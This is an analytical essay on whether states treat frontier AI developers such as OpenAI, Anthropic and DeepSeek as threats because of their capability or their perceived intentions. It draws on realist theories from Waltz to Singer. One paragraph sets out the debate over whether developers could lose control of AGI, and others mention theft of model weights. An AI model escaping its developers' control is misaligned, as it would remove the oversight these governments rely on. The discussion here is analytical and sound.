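# How States Respond to Frontier AI Developers: Capabilities versus Declared Intentions

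## What does it mean to judge an AI developer by its capability or by its intentions?

A frontier AI developer is a company, or the state behind it, that builds AI systems at or near the current limit of capability. Examples include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Zhipu in China. Their systems write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities can be used for cyberattacks, surveillance or weapons research. Governments therefore treat these companies as a matter of national security as well as commerce. They write strategies about them, withhold chips from some, bar the products of others from government offices, and discuss the dangers with one another.

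A government that acts against a developer may be responding to what the developer can do or to what it thinks the developer (or the developer's government) wants. Perceived intentions are the more likely explanation when the government treats two equally capable developers differently, and capability is more likely when its treatment of one developer changes as that developer's systems improve.

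Dario Amodei's response to DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, may involve judgments of both capability and intentions. In early 2025, after DeepSeek had released models close to the best American ones, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, that three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier and that one Chinese company now could too. He had also just written that DeepSeek's releases made export controls (legal requirements to obtain a licence before giving foreigners specified goods or technology) "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". DeepSeek's aims had not changed in that week, but outsiders had learned how good its engineers were, so the added urgency came from capability. But Amodei did not propose cutting off similarly skilled American firms from chips. Capability doesn't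 explain that difference, which may reflect a belief about what a Chinese company or the Chinese government would do with such systems, or a commercial motive, since Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek.

### The basic terms

A developer's capability is what its systems, computing power and staff enable it to do, whatever its intentions. These resources are not always found together. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei notes that undemocratic countries other than China that host large datacentres could run frontier models on a huge scale, but could not advance the frontier without a company that trains such models. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, attributes the American advantage mainly to model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run a trained model, and to the infrastructure for running them. On her account, Chinese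 laboratories probably knew almost as much as American ones about how to build the best models, but the United States led in producing them, which takes capital, hardware and engineers. A government that fears a developer's capability may therefore be concerned about its chips or about its model weights, which a spy could copy.

Declared intention is what a developer or government says it aims to do or promises not to do. OpenAI's 2018 charter is an unusually specific example. The company aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project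 would succeed within two years.

Perceived intention is what other governments believe a developer aims to do. They infer it from conduct, ownership and type of regime as well as from words, and Stephen Walt's theory of alliances counts this kind of intention among the four parts of a threat. It can differ greatly from declared intention. In 2024 Amodei wrote in favour of an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead in powerful AI and use it to gain military superiority. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, reports that other people in the American and allied circles where the idea was gaining ground privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". If people close to the plan describe it that way, an official in Beijing would need little suspicion to see it the same way.

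A developer's intentions are no easier to judge from its conduct than from its statements. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Chinese developers, including Zhipu, are adapting new models to domestic alternatives to Nvidia's chips and plan in the long run to sell complete packages of chips and models abroad. It warns that the American denial of chips speeds up this work, which would make the work at least partly defensive. An observer in Washington could as easily see the same work as preparation for a long contest.

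Revisionism is the wish to overturn the existing distribution of power or rules between states. NIPP (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China is revisionist. It holds that "divergent preferences" about how to organise the world order drive the technology race, and it cites China's record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using national power to escape their enforcement. The entente is harder to classify. It would keep the present leaders in the lead, which sounds like defending the existing order, but China's leaders would lose some of their current standing. In the passage that Tegmark quotes, Amodei looks forward to adversaries who "give up competing with democracies" in return for a share of the benefits, and to an "eternal 1991". Whether that counts as revision depends largely on which feature of the order one takes as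 the baseline.

A prudent government might judge an AI developer by its capability alone, because intentions are easy to fake and quick to change. Amodei makes roughly this argument about biological weapons. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already double or triple a would-be attacker's likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He grants that few people who could use this help would want to, and that the motive and the ability may not occur in the same person. But he calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and an attack needs only one person with a rare motive.

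The argument works because the people in question are numerous and unknown. Amodei reasons differently about states, which are few and have records, and ranks them by access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first because China, more than any other country, combines skill in AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state, and he says he bears the country no animus. His judgement depends on both capability and regime, and would be different if either changed.

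### Whose intentions count

Theories of international politics developed around states, and a state that owns an army also decides what the army does. No single actor decides what a frontier model does. A company trains it, customers use it for their own purposes, the home government may be able to commandeer it, and a foreign intelligence service may be able to copy it. Amodei asks his readers to imagine advising a head of state about a "country of geniuses", 50 million people more capable than any Nobel laureate, that appears somewhere in the world in about 2027. His imagined adviser wants to know what the country intends, whether it could dominate the world by force, and who built and controls it, a question that earlier theorists could mostly skip because they studied states.

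Amodei lists AI companies as a danger, after China's ruling party, the democracies that compete in AI, and undemocratic states with large datacentres. Companies control the models and the expertise, and some could manipulate the tens or hundreds of millions of users they reach every day. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal.

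A foreign government may well care more about the developer's home government than about the developer. Werner notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used "we" in a 2024 newspaper article without distinguishing himself from the United States. She doubts that the state will always share this sentiment, and recalls that during the Manhattan Project and the Cold War, Washington told many physicists to comply or step aside. A developer's good intentions give outsiders little assurance if its government can override them, but they give some, because a company can resist, as Anthropic did in its dispute with Washington.

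Theft and seizure could also put a model in the hands of someone other than its developer. Werner thinks that protecting model weights would probably require the security the American government uses for top-secret intelligence, and that even this might not stop every theft. Amodei is worried, though less so, that a government with large datacentres on its soil could expropriate them and use the models inside. The easier theft is, the more an American company's model is also a potential Chinese capability, and the less the company's plans for it matter. Developers of open-weight models produce the same result deliberately, by letting anyone download and run them. Werner observes that Meta gave Chinese developers a foundation to build on by releasing weights close to the cutting edge.

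All of this assumes that somebody controls the system. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, disputes that. He expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and he calls the contest between the United States and China a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. On that view, the winner's intentions matter little. Amodei regards loss of control as a real risk, but rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable. Much of their disagreement over the entente stems from whether they expect developers to keep control. Without that control, capability is dangerous whoever has it, and there is less reason to study a rival's intentions closely.

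### What developers say they want

Leading developers in both countries say that they want to build general or superhuman AI. They differ over whom it is for.

OpenAI's charter gives the broadest answer, that AGI should benefit "all of humanity", and commits the company to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also argues that OpenAI must work at the cutting edge, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This makes the company's intentions harder to infer from the charter, since a company with benevolent aims and one that merely wanted to win would both build the strongest model they could.

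By 2024 the language had shifted. Altman warned in his article that if China took the lead, it would force companies to hand over user data and develop new ways to spy on its citizens or attack other countries. Werner sees American developers and investors more widely moving from talking about benefit to humanity to talking about rivalry between nations, and she explains much of this shift by domestic interests. Fear of China was almost the only argument that could win government money from both parties, and it helped companies resist unwanted regulation. She allows that Altman and Amodei may believe what they say. Whether or not they do, Chinese leaders also hear these warnings, and if they accepted that second place in AI means permanent subjection, they would have reason to race harder or try to halt everyone's progress.

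OpenAI then changed its language again. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published in April, names no rival state. He warns that "a small handful of companies" might control superintelligence, and proposes putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". *Built for broad benefit* (OpenAI, 2026) extends the worry to power in the hands of a few governments or individuals. Euronews (2026) pointed out that the new principles omit the promise to step aside for a safer rival. The nearest thing to it is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. He also commits to being open about when and why the principles change. OpenAI still had the 2018 charter on its website in August 2026, so a foreign analyst could find both the original promise and the new principles that omit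 it there.

Anthropic has been steadier and more openly geopolitical. North (2025), in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"*, quotes Amodei as calling it very important that democracies "have the upper hand on the world stage" when powerful AI arrives. Amodei hoped that they could turn their superiority in AI into a "durable advantage". North, a sceptical commentator, replies that a lead at the frontier would not stop hostile actors from doing great damage with primitive AI. Anthropic restated the aim in a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." In his 2026 essay, Amodei discusses at length the danger that democratic governments might turn AI against their own people. He wants firm limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda, but he still wants democracies to be strong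 enough to contain the autocracies.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talks mostly about research. He had made his money with High-Flyer, an investment fund that trades by algorithm. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the Chinese business outlet 暗涌Waves, he explained the move into large models by saying that AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next". In a later passage, translated in Sun's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (2025), he says that the point was not "to make a quick buck" but "to get to the forefront of the technology". He complains that Chinese companies have mostly let others innovate and then profited from the results, and he warns that with this attitude China will always be a follower. This is a kind of national ambition, and a foreign government could read a lot into it, though Liang's criticism is of Chinese business.

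Liang Wenfeng also favours open release. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces a translation of his July 2024 interview, reports that the company considers open source the dominant strategy. Commercial considerations have since become more prominent. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) reports that DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round, of 50 billion yuan, in May 2026, and that Liang himself put in 40 per cent. A purported transcript of his meeting with the investors then circulated on the Chinese internet. If it is genuine, Liang still had a route to AGI in mind, and he also discussed open release, pricing and the shortage of computing power relative to the United States. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* draws a business case for open models from the leaked minutes. Open release can therefore reflect both a wish to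 share and a plan to win customers, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each matters.

### What governments can do

Governments have six main instruments for dealing with developers.

- A national strategy states what a government wants from AI and often whom it means to outpace. Quaranto cites the one that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced in January 2026 to "accelerate America's military AI dominance".
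- Export controls deny foreigners the inputs to AI, or make them wait for a licence. Werner describes American controls on semiconductors and China's answering restrictions on gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need.
- A company blacklist singles out named firms and forbids or restricts dealings with them.
- A procurement ban stops public bodies from buying or using a developer's products, while private customers can usually carry on.
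- Pre-release review lets government testers examine a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it.
- Talks allow governments to exchange warnings, explain their aims or bargain over limits.

A policy that limits capability can be motivated by fear of intentions. A ban on chip sales leaves the buyer with less computing power, whatever the buyer wanted to do with it. Yet Amodei argues for such a ban against China on the grounds that the Communist Party would use the chips to build a totalitarian state and possibly to conquer other countries.

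## What do theories of international politics predict?

Most of the theories that bear on this question belong to realism, a school of thought that starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another. Realists agree that anarchy makes states wary, but they disagree about whether a wary state looks mainly at a rival's strength or also at its intentions. Because realists wrote about states and armies, their theories need some adapting to apply to AI developers, and a few of their assumptions fit badly.

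### Power alone

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the best-known modern statement of balance-of-power theory. When one state grows much stronger than the rest, Waltz expects the others to build up their own strength or join forces until they have offset its power, largely regardless of the strong state's intentions. By this reasoning, a country that pulled ahead in AI would provoke efforts to catch up even if its developers and government were entirely benign.

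Waltz claimed less than this about individual governments, though. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, point out that his theory concerns the international system, in which wars recur and balances keep forming, and they see a tension between the theory and how researchers use it. Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, adds that Waltz refused to assume that states act rationally. Waltz thought that explaining their behaviour would take a separate theory of foreign policy, which he did not provide. Strictly, then, he gives a reason to expect that somebody will eventually balance against a dominant AI power, but not that Washington will blacklist a particular company this year.

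Mearsheimer is more willing to predict what states will do. *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (The National Interest, 2014) starts from five assumptions: states are the main actors and have no authority above them; all can do one another some military harm; none can be certain what the others intend; all want to survive; and all think strategically about how to do so. He concludes that the most powerful states try to dominate their own region and to stop any rival from dominating another. The assumption about intentions matters most here. A state that wrongly trusts a strong neighbour may not survive, and even a correct judgement can become outdated when the neighbour changes its leader, so it is safer to prepare for what the neighbour could do.

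Mearsheimer still holds that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete", according to the magazine India's World. It reports that his 2026 article "The Iron Cage of International Anarchy" covers great-power competition since 1800 and over the next fifty years.

Mearsheimer's *The Gathering Storm* reports on its first page that the Australian government's 2009 defence white paper attributed the country's long security largely to American primacy in the region. This is awkward for his theory, because Australia had lived for decades with a far stronger power and found it reassuring. One could reply that the United States was an ocean away and could not easily have conquered Australia, but that reply is weaker for software, which oceans do not impede.

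### Threat instead of power

Stephen Walt shares some of this worry about powerful states. In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), he wrote that to ally with the dominant power "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence", and that it is safer to join states that cannot dominate their allies. But he thinks states respond to threat rather than to power alone, and he names four sources of threat: a state's total power, its nearness, its offensive capability, and how aggressive others believe its intentions to be. In his view, perceived intent is often crucial because a state that seems aggressive provokes resistance even when it is not the strongest.

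Walt developed the theory in *The origins of alliances* (1987) from diplomatic history and a detailed study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979. His most familiar example is the Cold War. The United States had more total power than the Soviet Union, so if states balanced against power alone, Western Europe and Japan should have leaned towards Moscow, but they allied with Washington. This is good evidence that power is not the whole explanation. It does not isolate the effect of intentions, however, because the Soviet Union was also much nearer to most of these countries and had a large army facing some of them.

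Some states bandwagon, which means they align with the source of a threat instead of balancing against it. Wikisum's *The Origins of Alliances*, a set of reading notes on Walt's book, lists a lack of available allies and a war already under way among the conditions for this. According to the notes, members of a balancing alliance can trust one another fairly easily because each joins to defend itself. A weak state that joins a strong one needs some proof that its partner will not turn on it, and the partner has to make a sacrifice to provide it. A small country without a frontier developer of its own might be in this position if it built its public services on an American or Chinese AI model.

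Walt gives no rule for combining the four sources of threat, so unless somebody fixes their weights beforehand, the theory can accommodate almost any outcome. If a government restricts a powerful and apparently friendly developer, a defender of the theory can point to the developer's power or offensive capability, and if the government leaves it alone, the defender can point to the developer's good intentions.

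### When defence looks like attack

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why states with good intentions can still frighten one another. The dilemma is that many of the means by which a state increases its own security reduce the security of others. Britain, for instance, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Before the First World War, Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, complained that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. The Germans knew that their colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet, so both governments could sincerely say that they were defending themselves.

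Jervis uses two games to describe the problem. In each, two states choose whether to cooperate (by disarming, say) or defect (by arming). In the Stag Hunt, each state most prefers that both cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. The games therefore differ in the states' intentions, since a state wants to exploit its rival only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But in both games the worst outcome for a state is to cooperate while the other defects, so even a peaceful state will arm if it expects its rival to, and an outsider who sees it arming can't tell whether it wants to exploit its rival.

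A peaceful state needs to be more confident that the other side will cooperate when misplaced trust would do more harm. Suppose that, in the Stag Hunt, joint cooperation is worth 4, defecting alone 3, joint defection 2, and cooperating alone 1. The state should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If cooperating alone means ruin, with a value of −20, the required confidence rises to about 96 per cent. These values are only illustrative, but two governments with the same opinion of a rival's intentions can reasonably adopt different policies if one would suffer more from being wrong.

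Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait for an aggressor to reveal its aims before acting to stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's aims were clear. The same issue divided Americans over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates foresaw almost certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union built the bomb first. The equivalent fear about AI is that someone will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. A government that believes this is possible is, like Austria, unable to wait safely for the leading developer to reveal its intentions, however far away that developer is.

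The security dilemma is milder when a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces by spending less than a dollar on defence. It is also milder when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Peaceful states can then recognise each other by what they buy, and they get warning of planned aggression because an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide.

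Participants in the disarmament conferences between the world wars disagreed about whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis grants that no clean definition exists, but he agrees with John Simon, the British foreign secretary, that many cases are clear. Fortresses, for example, cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker.

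Jervis also disagrees that capabilities alone determine how states respond to friends. He argues that a state which sees another as a likely ally will welcome an increase in the other's power, as Britain and France welcomed each other's rearmament after Hitler came to power. Britain and France also responded differently to the same German capability, because France saw Germany as more of a threat and was willing to sacrifice more for safety. But France bordered Germany, so proximity may explain the difference, which is the same weakness as in Walt's case.

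### Can governments read each other's intentions?

Governments can base policy on perceived intentions even if those perceptions are wrong. But a cautious government has more reason to rely on its perceptions if it can sometimes judge intentions correctly, and scholars have argued for decades about whether it can.

Charles Glaser is a defensive realist, meaning he thinks anarchy often gives states good reason to be moderate. He lists his own article "Realists as Optimists" (1994/95) among the main statements of that position. According to Mearsheimer, who reviewed his later book, Glaser holds that states can signal their intentions meaningfully, that rational states will usually prefer cooperation, and that they should show restraint when they must compete. Glaser presents this as a theory of what states should do, so it makes no firm prediction about a government that ignores good evidence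 or panics.

Mearsheimer denies that such signalling works, but his main objection in the review would hold even if it did. By Glaser's own account great powers have often acted recklessly, and Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all started wars that destroyed them. The first government to take Glaser's advice would live among others that had not, and it might sensibly seek as much power as possible in case one of them attacked. A government that relaxed because a foreign developer seemed responsible would face the same problem, since it would also be relying on the good sense of the developer's home government.

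Misplaced trust has had terrible consequences. Jervis thinks the lessons the British drew from the First World War predisposed them to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how leaders judge their adversaries, says the twentieth century might have been very different if British decision-makers had understood the scope of Hitler's aims.

David Edelstein accepts that a rising power's intentions are uncertain, but he expects established powers to respond by waiting. In an extract published by The Page 99 Test (2017), he describes the "now-or-later dilemmas" of the 1920s. Britain could take on the burden of constraining Germany at once or put it off, and Germany could press its claims at once or delay them. Britain was too occupied with short-term economic problems to deal with a possible long-term threat, and the two countries cooperated more than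 one might expect. In *Over the Horizon*, Edelstein studies this case along with late nineteenth-century Germany, the United States around 1900 and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. He finds that leaders tend to procrastinate and benefit from cooperation while they can, although they may later regret giving a rising state time to become dangerous.

Cooperation of this kind ends when the rising power changes its behaviour. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a summary of Edelstein's *Over the Horizon*, explains that a patient rising power which hides its strength lets others concentrate on short-term gains, while an assertive one makes them think about the long term and compete. Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, a review, places the book in a line of research suggesting that declining states also act on their beliefs about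 how easily a rising power's intentions can be changed.

Edelstein and Mearsheimer thus start from the same uncertainty but reach nearly opposite predictions, largely because they differ on how much leaders care about the distant future. Leaders who care most about the next few years would sacrifice little now to guard against an uncertain danger twenty years away, while leaders who care about survival at every date would sacrifice a great deal.

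Sebastian Rosato makes the fullest case for pessimism. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably shows its intentions. His policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), defines intentions as plans about the threat or use of force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know these plans, and they can lie about them. A state's goals are a poor guide to its intentions, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of research in English and Chinese, likewise says scholars should distinguish intentions from aspirations, motives and goals. The same distinction applies to AI developers. A company's wish to build AGI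 is a goal, and outsiders can learn little from it about what the company or its government would do to them afterwards.

Rosato then disputes the evidence that optimists offer. He argues that shared ideology has not kept the peace, since he counts Imperial Germany as a liberal power that fought four others in the First World War. States seldom cut their arms deeply, because doing so might leave them vulnerable. Powerful states can break the rules of the institutions they join. Past conduct is informative only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. Even if a government knew what a rival intended today, new leaders or new technology could change the rival's plans. Rosato also cites the 1932 World Disarmament Conference as evidence that states could not tell offence from defence, although Jervis found that states at these interwar conferences agreed about heavy tanks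 and guns.

In a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato examines relationships that other scholars regard as trusting, including Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds acute uncertainty and competition for security in all of them. His British-American case is from the same period as Edelstein's example of cooperation with the rising United States. Both accounts may be accurate, since governments can settle disputes and trade with each other while building warships.

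In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered Rosato's article, and the dispute remains unresolved. I don't think it depends on whether certainty is possible.

Rosato shows that governments cannot be confident that others have peaceful intentions. But a government may need only an estimate that is better than a guess, and even weak evidence can improve its estimate. How much the remaining doubt should worry a government depends on what the other side could do if its intentions were hostile.

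### Singer's formula

J. David Singer, an American political scientist, put capability and intent into one expression in 1958, in an article called "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma":

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Both factors are estimates, so the formula describes the threat an observer perceives, and the observer may be wrong. Because Singer multiplies the factors, the perceived threat is zero if either one is zero. If one is close to zero, the perceived threat is small unless the other is large enough to compensate.

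The invented scores below illustrate how this works. Capability has no upper limit, and intent runs from 0 (certainly harmless) to 1 (certainly hostile).

| Developer | Estimated capability | Estimated hostile intent | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong and friendly | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Weak and hostile | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Strong and hostile | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Friendly, after a tenfold improvement | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
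| The same improved developer, with a little more doubt | 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 |

The strong friend and the weak enemy are both minor threats. After the friend improves tenfold, a rise of 0.04 in its estimated hostility adds 40 points to the threat, while the same rise for the weak enemy would add 0.08 points. To cancel out the tenfold improvement, the observer would have to lower its estimate of the friend's hostile intent from 0.01 to 0.001, and it is hard to imagine evidence precise enough to justify that.

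Mearsheimer's and Walt's positions look like special cases of the formula. An observer who assigns every foreign power the same level of intent, because any of them might turn hostile, will rank threats by capability alone, while one who compares rivals of similar strength will rank them by intent. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how widely the estimates vary. Intent in the table varies by a factor of 90, so only a larger gap in capability would outweigh every possible difference in intent. If the observer never estimates anyone's intent below 0.1, the factor falls to 9, and capability determines the ranking in far more cases.

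Tang argues in *Fear in International Politics* that there are only two fundamental positions on coping with fear of uncertain intentions, and that neither follows from the theories' other basic assumptions. In Singer's terms, anarchy alone does not determine how low an observer's estimate of intent may go.

Neither factor in the formula has natural units, and multiplying them treats them as independent when they may be linked. Rosato lists shifts in power and new technology among the reasons states revise their intentions, so a developer's rapid progress could raise both factors at once.

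### What AI changes

Nearness, one of Walt's four sources of threat, matters much less for frontier AI. Jervis describes how oceans, mountains and even a lack of railways slow an attacker and give the defender time. These barriers don't slow a cyberattack or the transfer of a model's weights. Location still matters for datacentres, because the local government can seize them, but a distant country has less reason than before to feel safer than a neighbour.

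AI also makes it harder to infer a state's intentions from what it builds. Jervis observes that new transport links alarm other states more when they have no commercial value, because then only a military purpose can explain them. Nearly all AI systems have commercial value. A model that finds software flaws helps a company repair its products and helps an intruder break into someone else's, and the chips used to train it look the same in either case. Peaceful and aggressive governments will therefore buy much the same things, and Jervis expects the security dilemma to be severe when they do.

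Mearsheimer says that capabilities are reasonably easy to measure because they consist largely of material objects. Chips and power stations fit that description, but engineers' skill in using them is harder to measure, as the surprise over DeepSeek showed in early 2025. A developer can also keep its best model to itself. The case for judging rivals by capability depends partly on capability being easier to see than intent. If outsiders can see neither clearly, a government that claims to respond only to capability is also guessing, and its opinion of the developer may influence the guess.

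Waiting is less useful when a potential threat can grow quickly. In Jervis's account, peaceful states can relax because an aggressor needs time to arm. In Edelstein's, leaders can postpone a decision because the danger seems distant. If a developer's abilities can change substantially within months, the warning may come too late to use. Governments might respond by procrastinating less, or they might delay as before and suffer the consequences sooner.

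Control of an AI system could also pass to someone else. Jervis notes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and with AI the successor could be a government that seizes the system or a spy who copies it. An observer could therefore trust a developer completely and still worry about its security. If a hostile actor with an intent of 0.9 has a one-in-ten chance of taking over the systems of the friendly developer, whose estimated intent is 0.01, the average intent is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.1. This is ten times the estimate for the developer alone.

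AI may also change the underlying sources of power. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026, not yet peer reviewed) criticises scholars for treating AI as just one more capability. Power transition theory holds that a state's power comes from its population, economy and political capacity, and the paper argues that AI affects all three. A government that accepted this argument would care about a foreign developer's effect on growth as well as its usefulness for weapons, and would find it harder to call any leading developer harmless.

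None of these theories fits a government's relations with its own developers very well. Anarchy prevents states from simply relying on one another's promises, but a government has legal authority over a company on its territory and can inspect it, regulate it or order it to stop. Fear of a domestic developer's power or purposes may still influence the government's response, but domestic law and politics will shape it more.

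### Predictions for three cases

The entries concern a government dealing with a foreign developer. "Friendly" means the government believes neither the developer nor its home state intends harm, and "hostile" means it believes at least one of them does. The entries for Waltz extend his theory to a single government, and those for Glaser are advice to a rational government.

| Theory | (a) Strong and friendly | (b) Weak and hostile | (c) Friendly, suddenly improves |
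| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waltz: balance of power | Builds up its own developers or joins others to offset the lead | Does little | Tries harder to catch up |
| Mearsheimer: offensive realism | Treats the developer as a potential danger and seeks an advantage over it | Gives it low priority but tries to keep it weak | Responds quickly, whatever the developer says |
| Rosato: intentions are unknowable | Competes, because it cannot confirm the friendliness | Gives it low priority while it stays weak | Regards the shift in power as threatening |
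| Walt: balance of threat | Accepts the developer's lead or allies with its home state | Resists somewhat, and more if it has offensive abilities | Changes little unless the new abilities are offensive or intentions seem to change |
| Jervis: security dilemma | Welcomes the strength of a likely ally | Can wait if a mistake would be survivable | Welcomes it from a likely ally; otherwise takes alarm if attack is easy and warning short |
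| Glaser: defensive realism | Should cooperate if the evidence of good intentions is strong | Should defend itself with restraint | Should look for new evidence of intentions before competing |
| Edelstein: time horizons | Cooperates for short-term gains | Tends to put off a costly confrontation | Keeps cooperating until the developer or its home state becomes assertive |
| Singer: capability × intent | Sees little threat, but is sensitive to small doubts | Sees little threat | Sees the threat grow in proportion to capability unless estimated hostility falls |

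## How can policy evidence tell the two explanations apart?

A government's strongest rival is often also the one it trusts least, so most measures against that rival fit both explanations. China is the United States' main competitor in AI, and many people in Washington believe the Chinese government wants to overturn the existing order. Either the competition or this belief could explain a US restriction on a Chinese developer, so counting more such restrictions does not show which mattered.

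Policy evidence can distinguish the two explanations only when a developer's capability and perceived intent would lead a government to respond differently. Such cases are uncommon, and in many of them commerce or domestic politics could also explain what the government did.

### Four comparisons

The most direct test is to compare how a government treats two developers with equal capability but different perceived intent. If it restricts only one, the quality of their models can't be the reason. For the United States, the pair might be a Chinese company and a French one with equally good models. They would still be an imperfect match, because China has a much larger economy and army than France and could do more with the same model. A balance-of-power theorist could therefore attribute the different treatment to the two states' total power rather than their intentions. A domestic developer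 is an even worse match for a foreign one, because the government has legal authority over it.

It also helps to compare how a state treats one developer before and after a jump in capability. The developer's owner, home government and stated aims usually stay the same, so they cannot easily explain a new restriction. But the timing can mislead, because officials may have spent a year drafting a rule that they happen to publish a month after a release. A much better model also brings publicity and new users, and the government may be responding to those instead.

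These two comparisons are more informative together. Suppose a government rates one developer's hostile intent at 0.05 and another's at 0.5, and both developers double their capability from 100 to 200. By Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent, the perceived threat rises from 5 to 10 for the trusted developer and from 50 to 100 for the distrusted one. If the government restricts any developer whose score passes 60, it will restrict the distrusted developer just after the capability increase and leave the other alone. Capability then explains when the government acted, and perceived intent explains whom it acted against. A researcher who studied only the timing would attribute the restriction to capability alone, while one who studied only the choice of target would attribute it to intent.

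A change in a developer's stated aims allows a third comparison, provided that its systems do not improve much at the same time. OpenAI's principles of April 2026, which left out its old promise to step aside for a safer rival, are a possible case. If foreign governments did not respond to such a change, they might think intentions unimportant, or they might not believe what companies say. The comparison tests the effect of declared intention and can miss a strong effect of perceived intention. A new owner, or a law that gives the home government control of the company, would be more credible evidence of changed intentions. Expected policy can also affect what developers declare, because a developer that expects a ban has good reason to announce peaceful aims.

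The fourth comparison is between the triggers that officials write into their rules. A licence requirement for every chip above a certain speed, whoever the buyer is, uses capability as its trigger. A ban on every company from a particular country uses identity, which often stands in for perceived intent. A rule can also require both, for example if it covers only fast chips bound for listed countries. That resembles Singer's multiplication, because the rule doesn't apply if either condition is missing.

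The conditions that trigger a rule don't always show why officials wrote it. Drafters need conditions that exporters can check and courts can enforce, and an exporter can look up a chip's speed but not a buyer's hostility. Rules may therefore emphasise capability more than officials do. An official who distrusts one company can choose a technical threshold that catches it, and a list of distrusted countries may leave out those too weak to matter. Decisions on licences and exemptions are often better evidence than a rule's text, because they show which buyers officials approve when the rule gives them a choice.

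### Reasons depend on who gives them

Officials also explain their decisions in speeches, memoranda and intelligence reports. Yarhi-Milo found that different parts of a government judge a rival's intentions by different signs, so counting how often officials mention capability and how often they mention intentions may not tell the two explanations apart. Her book *In the Eye of the Beholder* examines American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials.

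Yarhi-Milo tested three accounts of how observers infer an adversary's intentions. On the capabilities thesis, observers look at the adversary's military strength, especially changes in it. On the behaviour thesis, they look at costly acts, such as invading a weaker state or signing a binding arms treaty. Her own selective attention thesis is that leaders rely on vivid information, such as impressions from personal meetings, and on whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies rely on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons. In each case, she checked whether observers' opinions changed when a given sign changed, and whether they cited that sign when explaining their opinions. The second check matters because two things can change together by chance.

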